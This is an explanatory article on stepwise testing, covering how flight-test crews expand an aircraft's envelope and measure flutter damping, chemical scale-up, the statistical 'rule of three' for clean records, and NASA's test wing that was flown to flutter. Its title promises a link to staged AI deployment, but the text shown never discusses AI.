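# Stepwise testing in flight test and chemical scale-up, and what staged AI deployment borrows from it

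## What stepwise testing is and the argument it rests on

Stepwise testing is a way of taking a new machine or process into conditions that nobody has tried. Engineers start where they already know how it behaves, go a short way further, take measurements, and use them to decide whether to continue. Two professions base much of their safety practice on this method. Flight-test crews take a new aircraft to higher speeds and steeper angles a little at a time, and chemical engineers take a new reaction from laboratory glassware to an intermediate plant and only then to a factory. AI companies now also release models in stages, with checks in between. How much any of these procedures can prove depends on when a safe step is evidence about the next one.

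### An aircraft and a reaction

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and angles at which it can fly safely. A new aircraft starts with a small envelope proven by tests inside the larger one its designers intend. Envelope expansion is the work of extending the proven envelope to match the intended one. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Amateur-Built Aircraft and Ultralight Flight Testing Handbook* (2023) has a chapter on it, which gives the objective as moving from known flight conditions to unknown ones in a series of planned steps. Each step is a test point, a planned flight condition at which the crew holds the aircraft steady and takes measurements before going further. *Test Point Flow* divides a test point into a setup, a procedure that generates the data, and a recovery that returns the aircraft safely to normal operation.

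*Stage Three* (Bingelis, 1989) describes a simple stepwise test that amateur builders can use to check a small homebuilt aeroplane for flutter, a self-feeding vibration that can break up the structure before the pilot has time to react. The pilot climbs high, wears a parachute, trims for level flight at cruising speed and slaps the control stick. If the stick does not start to oscillate, the pilot dives to pick up about 5 mph more and slaps it again. The pilot tests the ailerons and rudder in the same way. The steps continue until the aircraft reaches the speed the designer specified, or a speed 10% above the "red line" that its pilots must never exceed afterwards. The FAA is now more cautious and advises builders not to plan high-speed runs within 10% of the red line.

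The chemical counterpart is scale-up, which means moving a process from laboratory quantities to production quantities. Sulaiman's *Scale-Up of Chemical Engineering Process* teaches a 1985 definition under which a scale-up has succeeded when a commercial unit starts up and runs on a design based partly on smaller-scale experiments. Engineers often build a pilot plant of intermediate size to learn how the process behaves before they build or run the full plant. Because a pilot plant's main product is data, *Understand Pilot-Plant Design Specifications*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, advises against simply copying a commercial plant's specifications. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, some hazards tend to show up first in the pilot plant.

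Suppose a chemist has a reaction that gives off heat. In a half-litre flask standing in ice water, the thermometer barely moves. The company then runs several batches in a 100-litre pilot vessel, logs the temperatures, and uses them to design a 5,000-litre production reactor. The first step multiplies the volume by 200 and the second by 50, whereas a flight tester who goes from 150 to 155 mph raises the speed by about 3%. Chemists cannot take such small steps, because the company would have to buy equipment for every intermediate size. One pilot plant described in Bosman's *What is Your Pilot Plant For?* cost more than £5 million and took about 18 months. Both professions rely on the same argument, but the chemist has to use calculation to cover a much wider gap between steps.

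### From one safe step to the next

The short form of the argument, that the next step will be safe because this one was, is poor as it stands. Someone walking toward a cliff in fog could make the same argument after every safe step, including the last one before the edge.

The argument engineers rely on is longer. Nothing went wrong at the present condition. At that condition and the earlier ones, the crew measured a quantity that changes as danger gets nearer, and it is still well short of its dangerous value. Over the next step it should change roughly as it has so far, so it will still be short of that value when the crew gets there. If that forecast is wrong, the crew can get back. Whatever holds in the test will also hold later, when other people use the system for real.

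Any of those statements could be false, and five conditions are needed to make them all true. These conditions come from analyzing the argument, not from a published standard, though each has examples in working practice.

1. Danger has to change gradually with the quantity that the engineers are stepping. Water that somebody cools a degree at a time looks much the same at four degrees, three, two and one, and then it freezes. Where a system has a threshold of that kind, any number of good steps on the near side is compatible with disaster on the next.

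2. There has to be a warning sign, meaning a quantity that engineers can measure while conditions are still safe and that changes as danger approaches. Many aircraft shake before a stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Some sleek, fast ones, the FAA warns, may give no noticeable shake at all. Early X-ray technicians had no sign to go by either. As The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* recounts, they calibrated their machines with bare hands, unaware of any hazard, and many of them eventually lost those hands to amputation.

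3. The step has to be smaller than the remaining margin, the distance between the present condition and the one at which failure begins. This is harder than it sounds, because the margin shrinks with every step while the step usually stays the same size. On the very edge of flutter, by the FAA's account, a quarter of a knot or less can be enough to tip the vibration into growing without limit. A 5 mph step is about seventeen times that. A crew stepping by 5 mph therefore has to stop while the margin is still several steps wide.

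4. There has to be a means of recovery. Bingelis had pilots slap the stick only once the nose was rising and the speed was falling, so that if flutter began the aircraft would already be slowing down. Recovery does nothing to improve the forecast, but it makes a wrong forecast survivable. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), an order for the agency's own test crews, keeps the two jobs apart: a gradual build-up lowers the probability of a hazard, and a spin parachute, which helps to pull an aircraft out of a spin, lowers its severity.

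5. The test has to represent later use. A builder who adds fuel tanks to the wingtips cannot assume, the FAA cautions, that the aircraft will still come out of a spin as the prototype did. In chemistry the change may be in the raw material. Some problems, Bosman notes, emerge only when engineers give up pure laboratory-grade chemicals for the industrial kind. The usual remedy in aviation is to test past the point of intended use, and Kitplanes' *The Envelope, Please* puts this to amateur builders as something they owe their passengers.

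The steps alone cannot show that danger changes gradually. Good readings at 140, 145 and 150 mph fit a smooth curve and a curve that drops sharply at 152 mph equally well. Confidence that danger changes gradually has to come from other sources, such as a theory of the failure, ground tests, or experience with similar designs.

For that reason, a well-run programme compares each reading with a prediction made beforehand. Hashii and Thompson, in *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, describe how US Air Force and NASA engineers watch live data from the aircraft and use it to predict behaviour at the next test point. They also suggest scheduled pauses to "stop and consider", for instance between flights at 80% and 100% of the design load. The FAA tells its crews to leave enough time to evaluate each build-up point before continuing, to agree in advance on criteria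 for stopping, and to discontinue a test event if they find they have underestimated its risk. Under rules like these, an uneventful flight can still be a bad result if the reading is far from the prediction, because the crew has learned that it does not understand the aircraft and has less reason to trust its forecast for the next step.

### What a clean record can show

People who say that something "has been tested safely" may mean either that nothing went wrong in a certain number of runs or that the distance to failure has been measured. These two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because a careful test programme produces both at once, but they support quite different conclusions.

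Statisticians have worked out what the count is worth. The classic paper, by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, has the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought its result to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. Suppose every trial has the same probability *p* of failing, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set that chance equal to 5% and solve:

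(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For 100 clean trials, the rule gives 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%). For 30, it gives 10%, against an exact 9.5%, and Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for about that many trials or more. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million clean trials.

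That 3% is an upper bound, and the true risk may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds as estimates in further calculations, in the hope of being conservative, can backfire. It advises analysts to be candid and to use whatever else they know about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism also builds up when bounds are combined. Suppose a flight has ten separate phases, and 100 flights have been completed with no failure in any phase. The rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk of a whole flight. If it is instead applied to each phase separately and the ten bounds are combined, the same 100 flights give an upper bound of about 26%.

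The more serious limit for stepwise testing is that the rule assumes the trials are alike, while each step deliberately changes something. One hundred clean flights at 150 mph put a ceiling of 3% on the risk of another flight at 150 mph in similar circumstances. The rule doesn't connect that result to the risk at 155 mph, where the ceiling is still 100% because there have been no flights at that speed.

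A measured margin can bridge that gap. Suppose an ultralight has to withstand 4 g, or four times its own weight, and its wing has already carried 6 g on the ground without breaking. Gauges on the wing record strain, which is how much the material stretches. In flight, they show a third of the 6 g strain at 2 g and half of it at 3 g. A straight line through those readings gives two thirds at 4 g. The two flights have therefore produced a reasoned forecast for 4 g before anyone has flown the aircraft at that load.

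If the reading at 3 g were 60% of the 6 g strain instead of 50%, and the pilot still noticed nothing on either flight, the record would still be two clean flights out of two. But a straight line through the two readings would now give 87% at 4 g, the true curve might be steeper than that, and the wing would clearly not be behaving as it did on the ground. Someone who looked only at the count of clean flights would carry on, but a sensible crew would stop and find out why.

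The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows the danger of mistaking one kind of evidence for the other. Rubber seals failed to close a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped. Seals of this kind had eroded and leaked on earlier flights, but the shuttle had come home each time. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Richard Feynman objected that people had taken the successful flights as evidence of safety when the erosion was a warning. He compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

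Officials spoke of a safety factor of three because erosion on one flight had reached a third of the seal's radius, and in an experiment a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman rejected this reasoning because the design called for no erosion at all, and nobody understood why it was deeper on one flight than on another. The measured distance to failure was real for that flight, but nobody could use it to forecast the next one without some knowledge of how erosion varied with launch conditions.

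### Trial and error, and testing to destruction

Trial and error also works by repeated attempts, and it was common in early aviation. Otto Lilienthal made many successful glides before the one in which he lost control and broke his neck. The Wright brothers also lacked an adequate theory and had to learn from experience, but they took care to limit the harm an error could do. As The Roots of Progress describes, they sometimes flew their gliders like kites from the ground, and when they went up themselves they stayed low, over soft sand.

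Stepwise testing gets its data from readings taken short of failure, whereas the old approach that Flying's *Flight Test Safety* sums up as "fly, crash, fix" gets it from the crashes themselves. A crash during a stepwise test therefore means that the method has broken down. Trial and error has the advantage that it works even when failure comes without warning, but every failure has to be tolerable, which is seldom true for a large aircraft or a full production reactor.

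In testing to destruction, engineers deliberately push a specimen they are willing to lose past its limit to find out where that limit is. The result can be very valuable to a stepwise programme. Lind (2002), for example, could compare predicted flutter speeds with the true one because the data came from a test wing whose flutter speed was known exactly. But the test gives the limit of that specimen only. Applying that figure to a piloted aircraft assumes that the two are alike in the ways that matter. The crew tests this assumption by flying the aircraft towards its limit in steps and checking the readings against the prediction.

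## Flutter testing: measuring damping at rising airspeed

In flutter testing, crews track damping, which is how fast a vibration dies away, from one speed step to the next. A gust or a movement of the controls makes an aircraft's structure vibrate slightly, and at safe speeds the vibration soon fades. If it takes longer to fade at each higher speed, the aircraft is getting closer to flutter. At zero damping the vibration doesn't fade, and past that point it grows, often until part of the structure breaks.

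### How a wing starts to flutter

A wing can bend, which moves its tip up and down, and it can twist, which tilts its front edge up and down. Each motion has a natural frequency, the rate at which the wing keeps vibrating on its own after a knock. On the ground, the two frequencies differ, and bending usually has the lower one.

The air pushes on the wing with forces that change as the wing moves, much as extra springs would. These forces grow with airspeed and shift the wing's bending and twisting frequencies. On a wing prone to flutter, the two frequencies move towards each other until bending and twisting merge into one combined vibration. Whether the air adds energy to this vibration depends on the timing of the twist. If the nose-up twist is greatest when the wing is at the top of its stroke, the extra lift helps the wing on the way up and hinders it equally on the way down, so the air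 adds no energy overall. But if the nose tilts up while the wing is rising and down while it is falling, the air pushes in the direction of movement both ways and adds energy. Flutter begins at the airspeed where the energy gained in each cycle equals the energy that the structure and the surrounding air take out.

Flutter requires at least two motions to combine. According to *General Theory of Aerodynamic Instability and the Mechanism of Flutter*, the air forces would damp out a vibration of one kind alone. The motions need not both be in the wing. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) traces the first recorded case to a Handley Page bomber in 1916, whose fuselage twisted while its unconnected left and right elevators swung in opposite directions. Joining the elevators with a tube solved the problem. Fast aircraft are the most susceptible, but homebuilt aircraft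 have fluttered at 55 mph.

### Reading damping from a vibration

The simplest measure of damping is the logarithmic decrement. Engineers disturb the structure, let go, and compare the height of one peak with the height of a later one. If *x*₀ is the first peak and *x*ₙ is the peak *n* cycles later, the decrement is

δ = (1/*n*) ln(*x*₀/*x*ₙ)

Flutter engineers often quote a damping coefficient, *g*, which for a lightly damped structure is about δ/π.

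An imaginary aircraft's wingtip starts each test by swinging 10 mm. After four cycles, the swing has fallen to 5 mm at 300 knots, but only to 6 mm at 320 knots. The damping, *g*, can be calculated from the decay at each speed, and a straight line through the two values gives a forecast for 340 knots.

| Airspeed | Swing after four cycles | δ | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 knots (measured) | 5 mm | 0.173 | 0.055 |
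| 320 knots (measured) | 6 mm | 0.128 | 0.041 |
| 340 knots (forecast) | 7.2 mm | 0.082 | 0.026 |

The same line reaches zero at about 376 knots, so a step to 340 looks reasonable. Now suppose the swing at 340 knots is still 9 mm after four cycles, which makes *g* about 0.008. A line through the last two readings reaches zero at 345 knots, only 5 knots faster. The crew should slow down and stop the test, even though the vibration still died away and the pilot may have noticed nothing odd.

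Turbulence keeps shaking the structure, so there is no clean decay to measure. Engineers instead compute how the vibration's power is spread across frequencies. Each natural vibration shows up as a peak, which narrows as damping falls. Kehoe (1988), in *Aircraft Flight Flutter Testing at the NASA Ames-Dryden Flight Research Facility*, calculates damping as the peak's width at half its maximum power, divided by the peak's frequency. In the example above, if the wing vibrated at 3 Hz (three cycles per second), the peak would be about 0.17 Hz wide at 300 knots.

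### From flying fast and hoping to telemetry

In the early years of aviation there was no formal flutter test, and pilots flew a new aircraft to its top speed to see whether it broke apart. The German engineer B. von Schlippe carried out the first formal test in 1935. In *The Question of Spontaneous Wing Oscillations*, von Schlippe (1936) explained that it was difficult to determine when a wing or tail would start to oscillate, either by calculation or from ground vibration tests. He measured vibration in flight instead.

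Von Schlippe's method used a rotating off-centre weight to shake the aircraft at one of its natural frequencies. The crew measured the size of the vibration, flew a little faster, and measured again. Under steady shaking at a natural frequency, the size of the vibration is inversely proportional to the damping. Damping falls to zero at the flutter speed, so a plot of vibration size against airspeed climbs towards infinity as the aircraft approaches that speed. Engineers can use the plot to estimate the flutter speed before the aircraft reaches it.

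One weakness of the method is that most of the increase in vibration comes close to the flutter speed. If damping falls to zero in a straight line, the vibration doubles each time the remaining distance halves: once between 80 and 40 knots short of flutter, again between 40 and 20, and again between 20 and 10. The method can also overstate damping, because a shaker that has drifted off the natural frequency, or is attached where the structure hardly moves, produces a small vibration, which looks like good damping on the plot.

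German crews used the technique successfully on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during flight tests. Kehoe reports that the probable causes were inadequate equipment for shaking the structure and for measuring and recording its response. German engineers of that decade also concluded that flutter had sometimes occurred unexpectedly because shakers were badly placed. In one test of a Junkers Ju 86, the recording equipment was only a thin wire running from the rudder to a recorder at the observer's seat. The Ju 90 accident is therefore poor evidence against damping as a warning sign, because the crew probably lacked the means to measure it.

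American engineers tried the method in the 1940s and had similar difficulties. On the Martin XPBM-1 flying boat, they could not keep the shaker at the right frequency. In November 1941, a Cessna AT-8 escaped destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins", according to Kehoe.

The instruments then improved. In the 1940s, crews recorded vibrations on photographic paper, which they had to develop before they could read it, and a flutter engineer sometimes flew along to do the analysis on board. By the 1950s, radio telemetry could send 8 to 12 signals to the ground. Pilots increasingly held a steady speed while engineers on the ground analyzed the vibration and then cleared the next speed. In the 1970s, computers became fast enough to estimate damping during the flight, and the F-14 and F-15 fighters were among the first tested this way. Engineers still shake the structure, measure its response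 and work out how stable it is, as von Schlippe did.

### One test point from start to finish

Engineers begin on the ground by building a computer model of the aircraft's mass and stiffness. They calculate its natural vibrations, then add the air forces to predict which vibrations could combine into flutter. Next, in a ground vibration test, they shake the real aircraft and compare its vibrations with the calculated ones. Sometimes they also test a scale model in a wind tunnel.

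The crew uses predictions to decide what to watch for, but the predictions can be wrong. AGARD's *Advanced Aeroservoelastic Testing and Data Analysis* (1995), the proceedings of a NATO research group's meeting, describes an unmanned aircraft, HATT-X. Its canard, a small wing near the nose, fluttered destructively in a wind tunnel. Engineers replaced it with a stiffer, better-balanced one, which oscillated heavily in flight and broke.

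Kehoe, who led the structural dynamics group at NASA's test centre in California, described his team's procedure in 1988. When the team relied on turbulence to shake the aircraft, it usually began at the highest altitude, where the thin air puts the least pressure on the structure. The pilot held the planned speed and altitude at each test point. If the aircraft could reach the speed only in a dive, the team accepted data recorded within about 1,000 feet of the planned altitude. It usually avoided dives steeper than 30 degrees because the aircraft would pass through that range too quickly.

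Next, a device called an exciter shakes the aircraft through a range of frequencies to show which ones make the structure respond. It may then stay at one critical frequency for three to five seconds and stop abruptly, so that engineers can watch the vibration decay. If the aircraft has no exciter, the crew usually records about a minute of turbulence, or the pilot gives the controls a sharp knock.

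Sensors on the structure send measurements of its motion to a control room, typically over 4 to 10 channels. In 1988, each channel took about 30 seconds to analyze, and engineers normally did only the two most informative ones during the flight. They added the new damping values to the plot of damping against airspeed. If the values and the trend were satisfactory, the flutter test director cleared the pilot to the next speed; otherwise the pilot had to stay below it. The team analyzed the other channels between flights.

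The most dangerous part is accelerating from one test point to the next. The vibration changes too quickly for a proper damping estimate, so engineers have to judge the raw traces by experience. They can also watch a live display to see whether the bending and twisting frequencies are getting closer. Kehoe wanted continuous damping estimates to replace this guesswork, but in 1995 he still listed them as something for researchers to develop.

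Flutter testing takes a lot of repetition. The F-14 needed 489 exciter sweeps to clear its basic flight envelope, and two Gulfstream business jets needed 264 and 177. Each F-14 sweep took 15 seconds, so all 489 took only about two hours. Most of the effort must have gone into reaching the right conditions and holding them. Faster computers have cut the time per point, but the total time has gone up because engineers have used them to analyze more data at each point and more sophisticated aircraft have needed more points.

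### Why weak shaking misleads

A flutter test can measure the damping of a vibration only if something starts that vibration. In 1986, testers of the Transavia PL12, a small Australian aircraft, relied on turbulence and knocks to the controls to make it vibrate, and found no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. The weather shook the aircraft harder than the test had, so the test didn't represent later use.

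In an American test in the 1950s, the pilot kicked the rudder and nothing happened. Small rockets attached to the aircraft, known as thrusters or "bonkers", then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower, so the aircraft had already been past its flutter speed without anybody knowing. Stringham and Lenk (1958), in *Flight Flutter Testing Using Pulse Techniques*, report that a case of flutter below a speed already flown led testers to fire explosive charges routinely, as well as pulsing the controls, whenever they were building up speed.

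Friction in hinges and joints may explain how an aircraft can fly beyond its flutter speed. Friction can stop a small vibration but removes a smaller share of the energy from a large one. Another possible explanation is that a pilot's kick is too slow to put much energy into vibrations faster than about 10 Hz, so a critical vibration above that frequency may hardly respond.

On the B-58 bomber and the F-16XL research aircraft, weak shaking made the damping estimates scatter widely and often come out too low. Low estimates err on the side of caution, but weak shaking is dangerous because it can miss some vibrations altogether. Light-to-moderate turbulence properly excited only one of the F-16XL's natural vibrations, at 8 Hz, whereas a small exciter vane excited them all. The B-58's testers found that they needed shaking at least three to four times as strong as turbulence provided.

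Stronger exciters can be heavy enough to change the vibrations the test is supposed to measure. One system designed for the XB-36 bomber, but never installed, would have added 400 to 500 pounds to each wing. The F-16XL's vane weighed about 10 pounds. Thrusters are light too, but each fires only once. On most small aircraft and gliders, owners can afford only a slap on the stick, the method Bingelis taught amateur builders, so their crews have the least assurance that they have excited the vibration that matters.

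### Programmes in which the readings worked

Engineers flutter-tested the KC-135, a military tanker, after fitting it with winglets, the upturned wingtips that reduce drag. Pilots knocked the controls at rising airspeeds. The readings showed two vibrations, at 2.6 and 3.0 Hz, combining as their damping fell, and the team eventually decided that going faster was unsafe. Kehoe attributes the adequate warning mainly to the gradual fall in damping. Because the team stopped, the test could not show at what airspeed flutter would have begun. It provides good evidence that a team can use damping readings to stop in time, but little evidence of how accurately those readings can locate the limit.

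A test of the F-16 fighter carrying missiles, bombs and external fuel tanks gives better evidence on that. With this load, the aircraft develops a vibration that grows and then levels off, so pilots could safely fly all the way to zero damping. A straight line through the earlier readings had closely predicted the speed at which damping would reach zero. Few flutter predictions are checked this directly, because flying to zero damping is too dangerous on most aircraft. But this was one aircraft with one load, and on others damping has dropped too suddenly for a straight line to be useful.

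A more recent campaign involves the X-59, a NASA research aircraft meant to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. Speeds around the speed of sound (Mach 1) are the most critical for flutter, so Silva, Sanetrik and colleagues (2026) modelled the aircraft at four speeds between Mach 0.95 and Mach 1.05 in *Transonic Aeroelastic Analysis of the X-59 Aircraft Using FUN3D*. One calculation followed 49 natural vibrations as the air pressure rose, using damping values from the ground vibration test.

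The X-59 first flew in October 2025. Before the first supersonic flight, NASA (2026) reported that pilots had reached Mach 0.95 and that the team had reviewed its progress in late May before continuing. The early flights included what NASA calls a flutter excitation manoeuvre, which deliberately vibrates the structure. By its 25th flight, on 21 August 2026, the aircraft had reached its intended cruising speed of Mach 1.4, and NASA (2026) reported no unexpected instability or excessive vibration.

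This is encouraging, but a count of quiet flights is weak evidence about flutter. Hashii and Thompson looked at 26 serious flight-test accidents and found that none of those with a structural cause happened within the first 40 flights. Structural risk tends to rise later, as crews approach the edges of the envelope. The X-59 reached its cruising speed unusually early, so its record is stronger evidence than the number of flights alone would suggest. NASA also reports that handling, stability margin and structural loads have closely matched predictions, but it doesn't mention damping in that list, so outsiders cannot tell how much margin against flutter the tests have measured.

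The X-59 team also planned to fly faster than the mission requires. NASA gave the top speed as Mach 1.6. Warwick, in *Aviation Week*, gave the planned limit as Mach 1.5 and explained that the extra speed would provide an operating margin.

### The 15% margin for airliners

US rule 14 CFR 25.629 requires airliners and other large transport aircraft to be free of flutter up to 15% above their design dive speed, a margin that extends beyond the speeds anyone flies. The design dive speed is the highest speed the manufacturer designs the structure for, and it is well above normal cruising speed.

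The 15% margin applies to equivalent airspeed, which is airspeed corrected to sea-level air density so that equal values mean equal air pressure on the structure. This pressure rises with the square of equivalent airspeed, and 1.15² is about 1.32, so the structure has to remain stable under about 32% more pressure. An aircraft with a design dive speed of 400 knots has to remain stable up to 460 knots. US rules in the mid-1940s required a 20% margin.

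Aircraft need a margin partly because they change in service. Hinges wear loose, and repairs, fresh paint and ice add weight to control surfaces. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), its current guidance on the rule, advises manufacturers to include such variations in their calculations. It also covers failures such as a broken engine support, though over a smaller range of speeds.

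Flight tests go only as far as the maximum demonstrated dive speed, which is no higher than the design dive speed. Engineers cover the remaining 15% by analysis, supported by ground tests and sometimes wind-tunnel models. Pilots could not fly all of it, because the rule extends the envelope at constant Mach number as well as at constant altitude, and some of the resulting combinations of speed and air pressure would occur only below sea level.

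One common method of analysis requires that no important vibration become unstable below the design dive speed, even if the aircraft's structure has no damping of its own. The method also requires that none become unstable below 115% of that speed when the analysis includes structural damping of *g* = 0.03. An aircraft that met only the second requirement might rely on friction in its structure to stay stable at speeds pilots could reach.

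The FAA's guidance deliberately sets no minimum damping for flight tests. It advises manufacturers to look for a clear trend in damping as speed increases and, if they can't find one, to fly enough test points to be confident that damping isn't getting worse. Manufacturers must also show that damping doesn't drop sharply as the aircraft approaches the top test speed. A sharp drop would undermine the calculations for speeds up to 15% higher, where there are no flight measurements to correct them.

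## How far ahead damping measurements can see

Suppose a crew has measured an aircraft's damping at three speeds and found that it falls slowly as speed increases. The readings lie on a straight line that reaches zero at 540 knots, far beyond any speed the aircraft will fly. But other curves also pass through those three points, and one reaches zero at 380 knots.

| Airspeed | *g* on the straight line | *g* on the second curve |
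|---|---|---|
| 300 knots (measured) | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 320 knots (measured) | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 340 knots (measured) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 360 knots (forecast) | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| 380 knots (forecast) | 0.040 | 0 |

The measurements give no reason to prefer the line. If the second curve is the true one, the crew will get a hint at 360 knots, where the reading will be lower than expected. But a new line through the last two readings reaches zero at about 407 knots, so another 20-knot step might still look acceptable, even though it would take the aircraft exactly to its flutter speed. Real readings also scatter, so a tired crew could easily dismiss one low value as noise.

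Only flights that reach flutter can show which kind of curve real aircraft follow. Engineers had used several forecasting methods in flight tests, but those tests seldom came near the flutter speed, so nobody could say how accurate the forecasts were (Lind, 2003, *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*).

### A wing built to flutter

NASA engineers got round this problem by building an expendable wing. The Aerostructures Test Wing was 18 inches long, weighed 2.66 pounds, and stuck out sideways from a fixture under an F-15 fighter. The fighter's own flutter speed was much higher, so it could carry the small wing all the way to flutter. In *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer*, Lind, Voracek and colleagues (2002) describe a wing made of foam, fibreglass and carbon fibre, light and brittle enough that broken pieces would not damage the fighter.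 Six thin patches on its skin stretched and shrank when a voltage was applied, which shook the wing at frequencies from 5 to 35 Hz.

At each test point the pilot flew steadily for 30 seconds while the team recorded the effect of turbulence. The patches then shook the wing for up to a minute, and engineers in the control room calculated the damping. Four flights in April 2001 covered 21 test points but produced only 15 usable damping estimates. At the other six, the wing-bending vibration that later became unstable responded too weakly to measure. Most of these weak responses occurred at the lower speeds, and the team never found out why.

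After the last test point, at 445 knots equivalent airspeed, the pilot accelerated very gently. Flutter began at about 460 knots. Roughly two seconds later the wing broke near the tip, losing its boom and about a fifth of its area. The team had hoped to save the wing. The control room knew that flutter was close and told the pilot to stop as soon as it appeared, but the call took about as long as the wing took to break.

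### Five ways to forecast the flutter speed

Lind used the recordings to compare five forecasting methods. The most common is damping extrapolation, as in the example above, though Lind fitted a quadratic instead of a straight line because damping often doesn't fall at a steady rate. A second method skips the damping estimate and uses the outline of the vibration as it dies away after a knock, since the vibration lasts longer as damping falls. A third fits a statistical model to the wing's response to turbulence and uses it to calculate how close the wing is to instability.

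The fourth method dates from 1964 and takes its name from its inventors, Zimmerman and Weissenburger. It suits flutter in which two vibrations combine. Call their frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ and the rates at which they die away β₁ and β₂. A standard stability test on the equations of motion then gives a single number, the flutter margin, which simplifies to

*F* = β₁β₂ [ ((ω₂² − ω₁²)/(β₁ + β₂))² + 2(ω₁² + ω₂²) + (β₁ + β₂)² ]

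Everything inside the square brackets is positive. *F* therefore stays above zero while both vibrations die away, and reaches zero when one of them stops doing so. That happens at the same speed at which damping reaches zero, so the benefit lies in how *F* gets there. It depends on the gap between the two frequencies as well as on their damping, and it can start to fall while both vibrations still look well damped. Theory also gives the approximate shape of the fall, at a fixed Mach number, as a quadratic in the dynamic pressure *q*, the pressure of the oncoming air:

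*F* = *f*₀ + *f*₁*q* + *f*₂*q*²

Three test points determine the three coefficients. If *F* is 1.00 at a pressure of 100 pounds per square foot, 0.84 at 200 and 0.56 at 300, the quadratic through those values reaches zero at about 433. Pressure rises with the square of equivalent airspeed, so the last test point is at about 298 knots and flutter is at about 358. A straight line through the last two values would reach zero at 500 pounds per square foot, or about 384 knots. Knowing the right shape of curve therefore avoids overestimating the flutter speed by about 26 knots, which would be unsafe.

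The fifth method, the flutterometer, starts from a computer model of the wing. At each test point, the program compares the model's predicted response with the one the sensors measured. It then lets the model's stiffness, damping and air forces vary just enough that the range of possible responses includes the measured one, and calculates the lowest speed at which any wing within that range could flutter. This speed is a worst case rather than a best estimate. Engineers can calculate it from the first test point onwards because the model already contains a theory of how the wing will flutter.

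### What the forecasts were worth

During the flights themselves, the control room used damping extrapolation and the flutterometer. Lind and colleagues give the forecasts flight by flight.

| Flight | Fastest test point | Flutter speed forecast from damping | Flutterometer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 knots | nothing reasonable | 405 knots |
| 2 | 356 knots | scattered, then reasonable after 350 knots | 405 knots |
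| 3 | 438 knots | about 460 knots | 405 knots |
| 4 | 445 knots | 470 knots | 405 knots |

Damping measurements were scattered and showed no trend towards instability until the wing reached about 350 knots, three quarters of its flutter speed. Before then, a crew plotting damping against airspeed would have seen no sign that the wing would flutter at any speed. The other three methods that used only flight data did no better in that range. All four later converged on the correct flutter speed, with damping extrapolation and the flutter margin doing best.

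Although the forecasts converged, the last one still put the flutter speed 10 knots too high, an error in the dangerous direction. Engineers could also reasonably draw the damping curve in several ways, and the choice moved the forecast by up to 30 knots. At the final test point, where the method was most accurate, the wing was only about 15 knots from flutter, so the uncertainty was twice the remaining margin.

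The other usual warning sign, bending and twisting frequencies that move closer to each other, was of little use on this wing because the frequencies stayed apart until just before flutter, if they met at all.

Lind also tested the methods on groups of readings taken at the same Mach number, which is closer to what their theory assumes. With data from Mach 0.80, the five methods forecast flutter speeds from 852 to 886 feet per second, and the true speed was 871. With data from Mach 0.65, three of the five gave no usable speed, because their fitted curves reached zero only at negative or imaginary speeds. The turbulence method gave 2,867 feet per second, nearly four times the likely true value of 749. The curves needed three good readings, and at low Mach numbers the team had two at most. Some of the failure at low speed therefore came from poor shaking rather than the physics of flutter.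 Better exciters might have helped, but they could not have produced a damping trend before it began.

The flutterometer had the opposite fault. Its forecast was 55 knots too low from the first flight, and data from three more flights did not improve it. The team had programmed it never to reduce its allowance for error, because a fault in the model might show up at only some test points. A crew that followed the forecast would have avoided losing the wing but left about an eighth of the usable speed range unused. After the flights, the team revised the program and got within 10 knots of the true speed using data from any test point. They already knew the true speed by then, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

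Lind proposes using the two kinds of method in turn. Crews would begin with the flutterometer, because it gives a cautious forecast while damping is still uninformative, and rely more on the flight data as they approached the speed it predicted. This would have worked on the test wing, where damping began to show a trend at 350 knots, well before the flutterometer's limit of 405. If an aircraft's damping held steady until the last few knots before flutter, there would be a gap between the flutterometer's limit and the speed at which damping became informative. The crew would have to stop or cross that gap without a reliable forecast.

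The proposal also depends on a good model. In the team's first computer model of the wing, tiny changes in mass produced huge changes in the predicted flutter speed, so they had to replace it with one built partly from ground vibration measurements. Modeling was this difficult for a foam wing weighing less than three pounds, so a worst case calculated for a whole aircraft also deserves some suspicion.

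### Sudden flutter

Kehoe, writing six years before the wing flew, gave three reasons why flutter testing was still hazardous after sixty years of better instruments. Crews have to fly close to the flutter speed to detect that it is near. They cannot accurately extrapolate the damping trend from lower speeds to higher ones. And an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. The test wing's results support the first two reasons, at least for one structure. The third is the most worrying for stepwise testing, because if the whole change happens within a single step, no one gets a reading they can act on.

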